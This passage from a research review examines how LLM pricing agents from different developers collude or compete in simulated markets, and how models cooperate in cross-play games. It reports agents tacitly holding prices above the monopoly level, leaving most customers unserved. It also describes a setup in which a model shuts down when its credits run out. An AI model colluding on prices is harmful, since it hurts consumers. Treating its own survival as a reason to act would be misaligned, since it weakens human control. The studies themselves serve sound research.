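A run counts as settled if at most five of its last 50 rounds include a price change of more than 0.005. The DeepSeek average combines two outcomes. Half of the runs ended with profits close to the competitive level after a series of one-cent undercuts, and most of the others settled at clearly higher prices.

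In 14 of the 20 runs, the GPT sellers' prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, so their negative index doesn't mean that they competed. Prices this high hurt sellers as well as customers. When all four sellers charge 3.00, as in the all-Gemini runs that froze there, the demand formula implies that about 93 percent of customers buy nothing, compared with 24 percent at the monopoly price and 2 percent at the competitive price.

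Lee therefore also measured consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, on a scale where 0 is the monopoly outcome and 1 is the competitive one. The all-GPT markets scored −0.11 and the all-Gemini markets −0.19, so customers in both did worse than they would under a monopoly.

### What mixing changed

If mixing had no effect, we might expect a mixed market's index to be about the average of the indexes from its models' single-model markets. For Gemini and Claude, that average is 0.76. The table compares these averages with the actual results.

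| Mixed market | Index expected | Index observed | Price expected | Price observed | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.10 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1.90 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.29 | 0.35 | 2.46 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | 0.32 | −0.04 | 2.27 | 1.55 | 3 |
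| GPT and DeepSeek | 0.04 | −0.11 | 2.07 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One seller of each | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.08 | 1.41 | 5 |

The index was higher than expected in the three pairs that included Gemini, and lower in the other four markets. Across all runs, it averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee concludes that mixing models doesn't by itself reduce collusion and that the effect depends on which models are in the market.

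The average price was lower than expected in all seven mixed markets, although the difference was only 0.02 for Gemini and Claude. Profits can rise while prices fall because Gemini sellers on their own often charged more than the monopoly price, which is the most profitable one. Claude sellers on their own charged less than the monopoly price, and together the two averaged 2.08, very close to it.

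Customers did better than expected in six of the seven mixed markets. The exception was the mix of Gemini and Claude, where their surplus was −0.01 against an expected 0.01. Surplus exceeded the expected level by only about 0.03 for Gemini and DeepSeek, but by nearly 0.8 for Claude and GPT and for the market with one seller of each model. The natural prediction is therefore better supported for prices than for profits. But Lee didn't test these price differences statistically, and the largest ones partly reflect how badly GPT sellers overpriced on their own.

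The evidence on individual combinations is weak. With seven comparisons, one may look significant by luck, so Lee applied the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more tests. After this correction, none of the seven differences in the index was significant in Lee's main test. For example, the p-value for the increase with Gemini and Claude rose from 0.035 to 0.21. In a second test, which compares the ranking of runs instead of their averages, the drop in the fully mixed market was still significant after correction. By the p-values Lee reports, the increase for Gemini and Claude would also be significant in that test. The result for Gemini and GPT is the least reliable, since it was negative in the first ten runs and positive in the other ten.

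### Where prices stop falling

Lee attributes the pattern to how each model behaves early and late in a run. The next table covers every market in which a model appeared. An undercut here means a rival's price has just dropped at least one cent below the seller's own.

| | Average opening price | Rounds with a price change, 2–30 | Rounds with a price change, 31–200 | Undercuts answered with a cut, 2–30 | Undercuts answered with a cut, 31–200 |
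|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3.00 | 50% | 8% | 51% | 22% |
| Claude | 2.50 | 27% | 3% | 54% | 18% |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 77% | 27% | 63% | 31% |
| GPT | 1.87 | 40% | 23% | 23% | 30% |

Gemini and Claude sellers open above the monopoly price, lower their prices during the first 30 rounds and then almost stop reacting to their rivals. In the early rounds, a Gemini seller whose cheapest rival was 0.10 below it lowered its price by about 0.04 in the next round, but later by only about 0.005. The price the market has reached by then tends to last.

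Gemini starts with the highest price and stops changing it at the highest level, so it raises the price at which a mixed market settles. When Claude competes with DeepSeek, DeepSeek's frequent cuts lower the price early, and Claude stops reacting at that lower level. The fully mixed market has only one Gemini seller and three rivals that usually start lower, and half of its runs ended near the competitive profit.

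A high opening price isn't enough to keep prices high. DeepSeek opened higher than Claude on average, yet all-DeepSeek markets ended much lower because DeepSeek sellers kept cutting their prices. Lee didn't vary opening prices independently of the models. If the software set Gemini's first price to 2.50, the results would show how much of Gemini's influence comes from its opening price.

### Why GPT sellers keep the market moving

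Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. Mixing models wasn't the cause, because without GPT, 50 of 60 mixed runs and 52 of 60 single-model runs settled.

GPT's plans contained no profit calculations. GPT mostly planned to stay near its rivals' prices and adjust if the gap became too large, so a group of GPT sellers has no particular price to settle on. If one seller changes its price, the others follow. Lee argues that other models treat these small changes as market signals and respond, which prompts GPT to change its price again. "Cooperate", "coordinate" and related words appeared in 53 percent of Gemini's notes and 46 percent of Claude's, but in only 0.5 percent of GPT's.

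Part of this result follows from the definition of a settled run. A price change by any seller counts against settling, so one seller that keeps changing its price can prevent a market from settling even if its rivals ignore it. All the GPT sellers also ran a very small model with minimal reasoning, and a larger GPT model might behave differently.

### The seller that holds the price up earns less

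In markets with two models, the sellers that kept prices high didn't earn the most profit. DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT.

The market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers shows why. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. If every seller charged its model's average price, the demand formula would give each DeepSeek seller 25 percent of the customers and each Gemini seller just under 20 percent. A DeepSeek seller would then earn about 0.197 per round and a Gemini seller 0.167. If both Gemini sellers matched the lower price, all four would earn 0.178. But Gemini sellers rarely respond to undercuts once the market has settled, so the gap persists.

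Lee compares this with price leadership, a theory economists developed for human-run firms. In a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and colleagues, a group of leading firms holds back output to keep the price high, while the remaining firms take that price as given and sell as much as they want. The followers do better because they get the high price without holding back output. Lee's sellers had equal costs and no assigned roles, so the models' behavior determined which sellers led and which followed.

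Leading can still be worthwhile. Gemini sellers had an index of 0.88 when they shared a market with Claude, up from 0.72 on their own. Most of these runs ended in a tie, and Claude was ahead in the other six. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, Gemini's index was 0.59, while DeepSeek's rose to 0.87 from 0.24 on its own.

The ranking is less consistent when all four models share a market. In Lee's figures, Claude came first (0.16), followed by DeepSeek (0.12), Gemini (0.09) and GPT (−0.29), although Lee says the same order appears there.

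Sellers running the same model can also fall into these roles. Bichler and colleagues paired two Gemini 3 Flash sellers in their winner-takes-all market. One posted a single price based on the raw history, and the other worked from a summary and gave a range of prices with probabilities. When both could see the rival's price, the first seller charged the highest permitted price throughout the last 100 rounds. The second matched that price two-thirds of the time and slightly undercut it the other third, earning 66 percent of the profit. Joint profit was still 98 percent of the monopoly level.

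They call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". It also appeared when the second seller couldn't see its rival's price, though the market price then moved in cycles and was lower on average. Each of these markets ran only once. In similar markets with three sellers, mixing the two setups brought prices down to about the competitive level.

### Different instructions and different data

Lee gave every seller the same instructions and information. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, from January 2026, varied how patient the sellers were and what data they could see. It begins with a mathematical model in which two sellers keep prices high by each threatening to return to the competitive price forever if the other cuts its price. The threat works only if both sellers are patient enough, so one impatient seller makes the arrangement fail.

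The same model covers sellers who can't always see what their rival charges. Let D be a seller's profit from undercutting, C its profit when both charge the high price, and N its competitive profit. If the rival notices a cut with probability ρ, the seller needs a discount factor of at least

(D − C) / [D − C + ρ(C − N)].

With the two-seller profits from the standard pricing game (0.412, 0.337 and 0.223), the threshold is about 0.4, as before, if the rival always notices a price cut. It rises to 0.57 if the rival notices half the time and to 0.87 if it notices one cut in ten. If the rival never notices, no seller is patient enough to resist cutting its price.

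The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition and up to 1,000 rounds per run. The prompt gave each seller a discount factor of 0.95 (patient) or 0 (impatient). Two patient sellers charged 1.80, 22 percent above the competitive price. The increase over the competitive price was 10 percent when one seller was impatient, and 7 percent when both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices.

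These results match the direction of the predictions but not their size. In theory, a seller with a discount factor of 0 can't sustain any collusion, and neither can a pair in which one seller never sees the other's prices, but prices stayed above the competitive level in both cases.

It is also unclear whether the difference between the sellers caused the drop. Two patient sellers charged 1.80, two impatient sellers charged the competitive price of 1.47, and the mixed pair charged 1.62, close to the midpoint of about 1.64. Replacing one patient seller with an impatient one therefore had about half the effect of replacing both, as we would expect if only the average level of patience mattered. The same comparison can't be made for data access, because the experiment didn't include a pair in which neither seller could see the other's prices.

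A smaller test of GPT-5 mini, with five runs per condition, again shows why prices and profits should be examined separately. Two patient sellers charged 2.31 on average, well above the two-seller monopoly price of 1.93. Making one of them impatient lowered the average to 2.00. By the demand formula, two sellers earn about 0.24 each if both charge 2.31 and about 0.33 each if both charge 2.00. The difference in patience therefore lowered prices but probably raised profits considerably.

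### Adding sellers

The same paper reports that collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows from two to five, when all are patient copies of one model. It measures every price lift against the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The last column corrects for this using the same demand formula.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Published lift | Corrected lift |
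|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

After the correction, four sellers raised prices about as much as two did. The figure for five sellers is the lowest price in the final round, so their average price was at least that high. Larger groups took longer to agree on a price, and groups of five never met the paper's standard, which requires all prices to stay within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds. The number of sellers therefore had a clearer effect on how stable prices were than on how high they were.

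### Different algorithms and different model sizes

None of the 20 runs that paired the patient language model with a Q-learning program reached a stable high price. The Q-learning program had first trained against another Q-learning program. Prices were 2 percent above the competitive level in the 10 runs where it then stopped learning, and 8 percent above in the 10 where it kept learning as it played. These figures again use the lower of the two final prices, so they aren't directly comparable with the averages for pairs that settled.

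*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* attributes this to incompatible ways of signaling. The language model's notes described holding a steady price to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning program kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually cut its own.

A simpler explanation is that the program had learned to play against a different partner. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, found that two Q-learning programs trained separately could earn less than the competitive profit when paired, if they didn't adapt. Both used the same kind of algorithm, so an unfamiliar partner alone can be enough to prevent coordination.

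Sellers that use different kinds of algorithms can also coordinate. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple program that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a round without one. The language model matched the program's price from round 3. Because equal prices split the customers, the program made a sale every round and kept raising its price. Both reached the highest permitted price in round 21 and stayed there. This was a single run, but it shows that a language model can lead a very basic algorithm to high prices.

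A language model that worked from summaries of its own results competed against four standard learning algorithms and mostly won by undercutting. It earned 71 to 72 percent of the total profit over 2,000 rounds, in ten runs against each algorithm. A seller could therefore have good reason to adopt a language model even if it doesn't raise prices.

Evidence from real markets is also mixed. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins in German markets with two gas stations rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Lee also cites Brown and MacKay, who found that prices rise for all sellers when some adopt faster pricing technology than others.

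A difference in model size had little effect on the final price. When a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 competed with a 14-billion-parameter version, prices were 21 percent above the competitive level, almost the same as with two copies of the larger model. Prices took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. Both models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so this is a weak test of what happens when sellers use models from unrelated developers.

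The paper describes the larger model as the leader and the smaller one as the follower. In the run it presents in detail, the smaller model charged more on average during the first 344 rounds (1.89 versus 1.82), although it changed its price more often. The larger model later settled at about 1.75 and the smaller one at about 1.80, so the supposed leader ended up with the lower price and probably the higher profit, the reverse of what happened to Gemini in Lee's markets.

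### Dividing a market between different models

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied the market-division game of Lin and colleagues, in which two firms choose how much of two goods to produce. They rated each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). The rating rises when each firm concentrates on one good and when one firm dominates each good, compared with the competitive equilibrium. Without any rules against collusion, the average ratings over 15 runs per pair were:

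| Firms | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

Pairs of different models had an average rating of 3.22, and pairs of copies averaged 2.98. Ratings varied by about one point from run to run, so a gap of 0.24 between two sets of 45 runs may well be due to chance. The ratings give no sign that using two developers made the firms less collusive.

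Different models may have less trouble in this game because the firms have unequal costs. If each firm can produce one of the goods more cheaply, both can see which good to specialize in without needing to think alike. But Luo and colleagues found that unequal costs greatly reduced collusion in a pricing game in which players chose their strategies rationally.

The ratings are also weak evidence about prices, because firms can divide up two goods and still produce so much that prices stay fairly low. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that the firms in the original experiment often produced more than a monopolist would.

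### A replay of a human experiment

None of these studies compares a mixed group of models with people in the same market. A dataset from Lee (2026), in *Bertrand_AI*, could help. It uses language models to repeat a pricing experiment that Lee and Hoffman ran with people. Groups of three sellers set prices for 30 rounds under six conditions that varied how often they could chat. In half of the 240 groups, one seller ran Claude Sonnet 4.6, one ran GPT-4o and one ran Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the other half, all three ran Gemini 2.5 Flash.

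The dataset's description dates the data to March and April 2025, but Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.6 until 2026. The dataset appeared in May 2026, so the year is probably a typo, although the model name could be wrong instead.

The design can show whether either kind of group prices like people do, but it can't isolate the effect of mixing models. Two sellers in each mixed group run models other than Gemini, and those models might price differently from Gemini even among their own copies. Separating the two effects would require all-Claude and all-GPT-4o groups.

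### Which differences lower prices?

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they changed different things. Lee changed the model, while *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* mostly kept the model the same and changed its instructions or data. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also changed the model, but in a game where firms could profit by specializing.

How sellers react to each other seems to affect prices more than whether they share a developer. Prices usually fell when at least one seller kept undercutting, as DeepSeek did, or had instructions to consider only the current round. They stayed high when every seller stopped reacting after the first few dozen rounds, as Gemini and Claude did.

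The number of model vendors in a market is therefore a poor measure of how competitive the market is. Two firms that use Gemini and Claude could charge close to the monopoly price, while two that use the same model might compete harder if one tells its agent to maximize this week's profit. A regulator would learn more by running the firms' pricing agents against each other, with their real instructions and data, and recording prices and profits.

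## What happens to cooperation when different models meet?

In the experiments so far, two different models usually cooperate if each would cooperate with a copy of itself, but they usually stop if one of them tends to defect. An agent's beliefs about its partner can also affect whether it cooperates, although this effect depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Nearly all of this evidence comes from pairs of agents.

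### How to read a cross-play table

A cross-play table lists the same models down the side and across the top. Each cell gives the result when the row model plays with the column model, so the diagonal shows self-play and the other cells show whether those results hold with a different partner. Here is an invented example for a game in which both partners receive the same score, from 0 to 10.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
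|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| **Model B** | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| **Model C** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Models A and B play perfectly with their own copies and fail completely with each other. Neither is bad at the game, so they must have incompatible ways of playing it. Model C gets 4 with everyone, including itself, so it probably just plays badly. The average score is 8 in self-play and 2.7 in cross-play, but these averages don't distinguish the incompatibility between A and B from C's apparently poor play.

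### Private conventions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers in this field often study cooperation with Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other hints about colors and ranks and try to build five stacks in the right order, for a maximum score of 25.

Agents that practice only with themselves can score very well by inventing codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means the partner should play its leftmost card. A partner that never learned the code will misread the hint.

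In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) paired agents from separate runs of the same training method. With one existing method, agents coordinated with the partner they had trained with but with none of the others. The paper's remedy, other-play, favors strategies that would still work if interchangeable features of the game, such as its colors, were swapped, so it discourages codes that depend on a particular color, such as blue.

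Other-play helped, but it left a large gap between self-play and cross-play scores in three-player Hanabi. According to *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021), agents trained with other-play averaged 23.98 points in self-play and 17.36 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. A newer method that discourages private codes scored 20.52 in self-play, about three and a half points lower, and 20.41 in cross-play, about three points higher.

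Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, trained agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in four simulated tasks. The best method used practice partners that a language model had designed to behave differently from one another. One baseline agent instead practiced with partners that had each trained only with themselves. In two of the tasks, it scored zero with its worst new partner. One was to meet at any of four equally good landmarks, and the other was a cooking game in which the agent almost never put an onion in a pot and so depended on its partner to do it. In the remaining two tasks, its worst score was closer to that of the best method (0.71 versus 0.76, and 1.04 versus 1.33).

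In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) define a convention as a group of strategies that work well together, and find conventions by looking for clusters in a cross-play table. They also train agents to find out what a partner can do. In a matching game with better and worse options, agents using most other methods adopted the partner's choice within one to three rounds, while their agent tried alternatives for three to six. This lowered its reward by up to 5 percent with partners that never changed, but raised it by 10 to 50 percent with partners that could adapt. Agents that only adapt can get stuck, each waiting for the other to commit.

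Language models learn mostly from text rather than from playing these games with copies of themselves, so they have had less opportunity to develop private codes. Models from different developers also share many focal points. In a dilemma, cooperation more often fails because one of the models defects.

### One small model that defects

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, tested four open models from 2024 (Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion). The models played the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, the battle of the sexes and matching pennies for 50 rounds each, with a prompt that told them to maximize their own payoff. One version of the prompt demanded a one-word answer, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third allowed private reasoning. There were 12 pairings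 of different models, counting each pair once for each order of play. With four games and three prompts, that made 144 combinations, each run ten times.

They measured the distance between the players' behavior and the nearest Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, which had the same payoffs as the table near the start of this report, the distance is

√(2(a² + b²)),

where *a* and *b* are the two players' cooperation rates. It is 0 if both always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. The results with one-word answers were:

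| | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 8B** | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| **Llama 70B** | 0.07 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Qwen 32B** | 0.09 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| **Qwen 72B** | 0.07 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Every pairing that included Llama 8B collapsed into mutual defection. A distance of 0.08 means each player cooperated in about two of the 50 rounds. The three larger models always cooperated with one another, so each earned 150 points per game, compared with roughly 50 when paired with Llama 8B.

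Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the defection of the small model, Llama 8B, contagious. It spreads because the larger model responds to a defector by defecting. But half of the pairings combined two different larger models, and those cooperated as fully as copies of the same model did. Cooperation collapsed because Llama 8B defected, not because different models were paired. The experiment covered only pairs, so it can't show that one defector would make cooperation collapse in a larger group.

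Even the larger models cooperated less when they reasoned step by step. Between copies of the same model, the average distance fell from 2.00 to 0.44 for Qwen 32B, 0.29 for Qwen 72B and 0.00 for Llama 70B. When different models played each other, step-by-step reasoning weakened both the cooperation between larger models and the collapse with the small one, though results varied widely between runs.

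The names of the actions also affected cooperation. The next table shows how often the first player cooperated in self-play, with one-word answers and the same payoffs throughout.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Doesn't name the game | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Also calls the actions Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

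The model that had caused cooperation to break down across the group cooperated more than the others when the labels were neutral. All the cross-play games used the original labels, so defection might spread quite differently under another description of the same game.

### The proposed mechanism inside the models

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked for the cause inside the models. A language model processes its input in a series of layers, and they used a technique called the logit lens to estimate which answer the model would give if it stopped after each one. Through the first three-quarters of Llama 8B's 32 layers, defecting was the more likely answer. The probability of cooperating then jumped to 0.95 near the end, before the final layer cut it to 0.39. Llama 70B showed a similar late jump but ended at 0.82, and Qwen 72B ended at 0.59. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call the jump a cooperative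 override. In Llama 8B, it disappeared when the actions were named Circle and Square.

To test whether this activity affects the model's choice, the researchers identified a direction in Llama 8B's internal activity associated with cooperating, then set the strength of that component at a single layer. Raising the strength from the lowest setting to the highest steadily increased the probability of cooperating from 0 to 0.93, and the model still wrote fluent text. Switching off the five attention heads that attended most to the partner's past moves changed the probability by only 0.04, which suggests that those heads aren't responsible for the effect.

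The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. Repeating the search with new prompts consistently produced a different direction, and strengthening it never raised the probability of cooperating above 0.51. The interventions were also run only on Llama 8B.

They also argue that the three models' final probabilities of cooperating match how much each model cooperates when it reasons step by step. Their results contradict this, because Llama 70B had the highest final probability but cooperated the least when reasoning step by step.

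The order in which the prompt listed the actions makes another result hard to interpret. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to attend the same event, but player A prefers the opera and player B prefers football. In 11 of the 12 pairings with one-word answers, the models mostly or always chose the opera, whichever model was player A. The role of player A may carry an advantage, or the models may have favored the opera because the prompt listed it first. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos caution that they can't separate the two explanations. Listing football first in half of the games would have separated them.

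### Is a copy the most cooperative partner?

Most of the 16 models that Affonso paired with one another cooperated at least as much with their own copies as with other models, so cooperation in self-play was roughly an upper bound on cooperation in cross-play. The actions had neutral labels such as J and F, so the models weren't responding to the word "cooperate".

The way models respond to their partners can. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent had cooperated (*c*) and after its opponent had defected (*d*). If the opponent cooperates in a share *p* of rounds, the model's own expected cooperation rate after the first round is

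d + (c − d)p.

The last two columns of the table apply this formula to a cooperative and an uncooperative partner.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Partner cooperates 80% | Partner cooperates 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 67% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 56% | 18% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 57% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 16% | 21% |
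| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 2% | 1% |

The estimates are rough because the measured rates pool ten games and every kind of opponent. Still, they show why a cooperative model does best with its copy. The copy is more cooperative than the average partner, and the model reciprocates. GPT-5 Nano defects regardless of its partner. The formula also implies that a model that reciprocates but cooperates less than average should cooperate more with others than with its copy. Whether self-play is an upper bound therefore depends partly on which other models are in the test.

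A model's own copy isn't always its best partner in coordination games either. In the battle of the sexes, Qwen 32B finished farther from an equilibrium with its own copy (0.30) than with any of the other three models (0.00 to 0.18). At temperature zero, its copies kept switching between the two events but never chose the same one in any of the 50 rounds.

The frontier models, which played only fixed strategies, rarely cooperated after a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 did so after 4.5 percent of defections, and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 0.4 percent. One accidental defection could therefore end cooperation for the rest of a game.

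### Stronger opponents or identical ones?

In competitive games, self-play and cross-play can also differ because the opponents differ in skill. In *SOCIALGYM*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) had ten models play 22 social games. In one, Werewolves, villagers try to identify and vote out the players who are secretly werewolves. As the werewolves, GPT-5-mini won 89 percent of games against other models but only 37 percent against itself.

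GPT-5-mini was better than most of its opponents in both roles. Its villagers also won 96 percent of their games against other models, which were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and seven open models with at most 32 billion parameters. In self-play, the win rates of the two sides have to add up to 100 percent, so at least one had to fall sharply from its level against other models, even if copies are not especially good at seeing through each other. To test whether copies recognize each other's deception, an experimenter would need a different model that is equally good at the game.

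The Werewolves results are also weak evidence about cooperation between models, because one model ran every player on a team. Another of the games, Dead Last, is a closer test, since a different model runs each player. Its last three players have to propose the same split of the prize. They agreed in 40 percent of games when players could talk during the game, but in only 2 percent when they couldn't. Copies of one model might have agreed more often without talking, but He and colleagues didn't run this game with copies.

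### The partner's behavior and the partner's name

Replacing a copy with a different model changes how the partner behaves. If the agent knows about the replacement, its beliefs also change. An experiment with four conditions can separate these effects.

| | Agent hears that its partner is a copy | Agent hears that its partner is another model |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner is a copy** | True description | False description |
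| **Partner is another model** | False description | True description |

Comparing the cells in a row shows the effect of the belief, and comparing those in a column shows the effect of the partner's behavior.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how models' beliefs about their partner's identity affect play in a public goods game. Two players received 10 points in each of 20 rounds, and each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. GPT-4o played with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played with Qwen3 235B. The prompt either described the partner as "another AI agent" or falsely gave the partner the model's own name. Some prompts also included an instruction to prioritize either the common good ("collective") or the model's own points ("selfish").

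The table shows how much the average contribution changed when a model was told that it was playing itself. Both players had the same kind of instruction, and each condition had 100 games.

| Study and instruction | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, collective | −2.25 | −0.44 | −1.10 | −2.83 |
| First study, selfish | +2.98 | +3.25 | +1.96 | +2.64 |
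| Second study, collective | −0.47 | −0.26 | +0.35 | −0.08 |
| Second study, selfish | +0.15 | +0.53 | −0.47 | −0.63 |

In the first study, seeing the model's own name led selfish agents to contribute more and public-spirited agents to contribute less. (The paper's text says at one point that contributions fell in both cases, but its table shows an increase for selfish pairs.) If agents believed that copies would choose alike, that could explain why the selfish agents contributed more, but not why the public-spirited agents contributed less.

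The effects nearly vanished in the second study, which reworded the prompt, no longer asked for reasoning, and stopped repeating the rules and the partner's name every round. Because the study made all three changes at once, it is impossible to tell which one mattered. The repetition may have had a strong effect, since Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on it and in one game took the seventh reminder as a sign that the game was competitive.

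Long and Teplica also had no condition that named a different model. Their results may therefore reflect whether the partner was named rather than whether it was a copy. Telling GPT-4o that it faced Claude would have separated these possibilities. Kundu and colleagues, who gave models a similarity score, found much larger effects, but their prompt drew direct attention to similarity.

*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) varied what models heard about a partner's reputation and how the partner played in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A good reputation and a generous strategy each increased cooperation. In one example, a model noted that its partner was known for cooperating and had expressed regret, but had defected in the first round. The model planned to resume cooperating only if the partner did so first.

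An agent that treats copies of itself differently might care about them, or it might only expect to benefit from helping them. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) describes experiments designed to tell these motives apart. In the simulated environment, a model earns credits by completing tasks, pays 10 credits per round for its upkeep, and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. It chooses between packages of tasks that also affect another model's balance. In one version, the model starts with 9 credits and its partner with 20, and the partner never learns about the choice, so the model can't expect anything in return.

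The tests change one reason to cooperate at a time. If a model cooperates less when its choice is hidden from its partner, its cooperation was probably aimed at getting something in return. If it treats two partners differently even though helping either would benefit it equally, it probably gives more weight to one partner's interests. If it treats them alike, it might give equal weight to both partners' interests or no weight to either's, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

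Perrault and Wilder found that different frontier models cooperate for substantially different reasons. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other settings, because describing the task or the agent's role differently can dramatically change a model's behavior.

### Larger groups and human comparisons

Researchers know much less about mixed groups with more than two members. Lee ran markets with four sellers but measured prices rather than cooperation. He and colleagues put three to six different models in some games, but they mainly ranked the players and didn't compare these mixed groups with groups of copies of a single model.

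A defector could affect a group differently from a pair. In the public goods game with four players, 20 points each and a pot that is doubled and split equally, each player ends with 40 points if all contribute everything. If one keeps its 20 points, it ends with 50 and the other three with 30 each, still more than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed. The three could therefore reasonably tolerate one free-rider. Models that reciprocate might instead cut their contributions until nobody gives anything, as happened in the pairs with Llama 8B. A useful experiment would replace the members of a cooperative group one at a time and record when contributions collapse.

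Such experiments would also need human groups, because people and models can respond in opposite ways to changing partners. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, people's cooperation fell from 56.1 percent with a fixed partner to 28.5 percent with changing partners, while cooperation by the small open model Phi rose from 28 to 50 percent.

In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2 or, in a control condition, with another person. A single exchange of messages before play raised cooperation with the model from 49 to 84 percent. When the players could communicate, people cooperated with the model at least as much as with another person.

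Negotiation research lacks a comparable study of bargaining between different models. Liang and Xu paired different models but had no human negotiators. Qian and colleagues included people but did not pair different models. A full comparison would use the same bargaining task, private information and payoffs for pairs of people, pairs of copies of the same model and pairs of different models, with each model playing both buyer and seller.

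## How far do these results carry over to deployed agents and to evaluation scores?

Nearly all the results so far come from simulated games. Applying them to real markets assumes that deployed agents will behave like those in the simulations. Treating a model's score in a game as a measure of its skill assumes that its opponents challenged it and that the rounds provide more than a few independent observations. A result can be a good guide to real markets but a poor measure of skill, or the reverse.

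### Pricing software at German gas stations

The closest field evidence is Assad and colleagues' study of German gas stations, where margins in two-station markets rose only if both stations had adopted pricing software. This suggests that the software changed how the stations competed, since we might expect a lone adopter to gain too if the software simply helped it find a better price.

These programs were not language models. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that sellers' algorithms are often much simpler than the ones behind modern AI. Assad and colleagues also had to use abrupt changes in pricing to infer which stations had adopted software, so they couldn't tell whether two rivals used the same product. Their study supports the general worry that automated sellers can weaken competition, but it can't separate homogeneous markets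 from mixed ones. This distinction matters because the effect of mixing models in Lee's simulated markets depended on which models were present.

### Claude agents trading for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with its own prompt and a $100 budget. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack without human intervention. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to exchange the items.

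Copies of a model can evidently run a working market when they have different owners and instructions, although one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. How well the market worked is harder to judge, because no group of people traded the same items directly.

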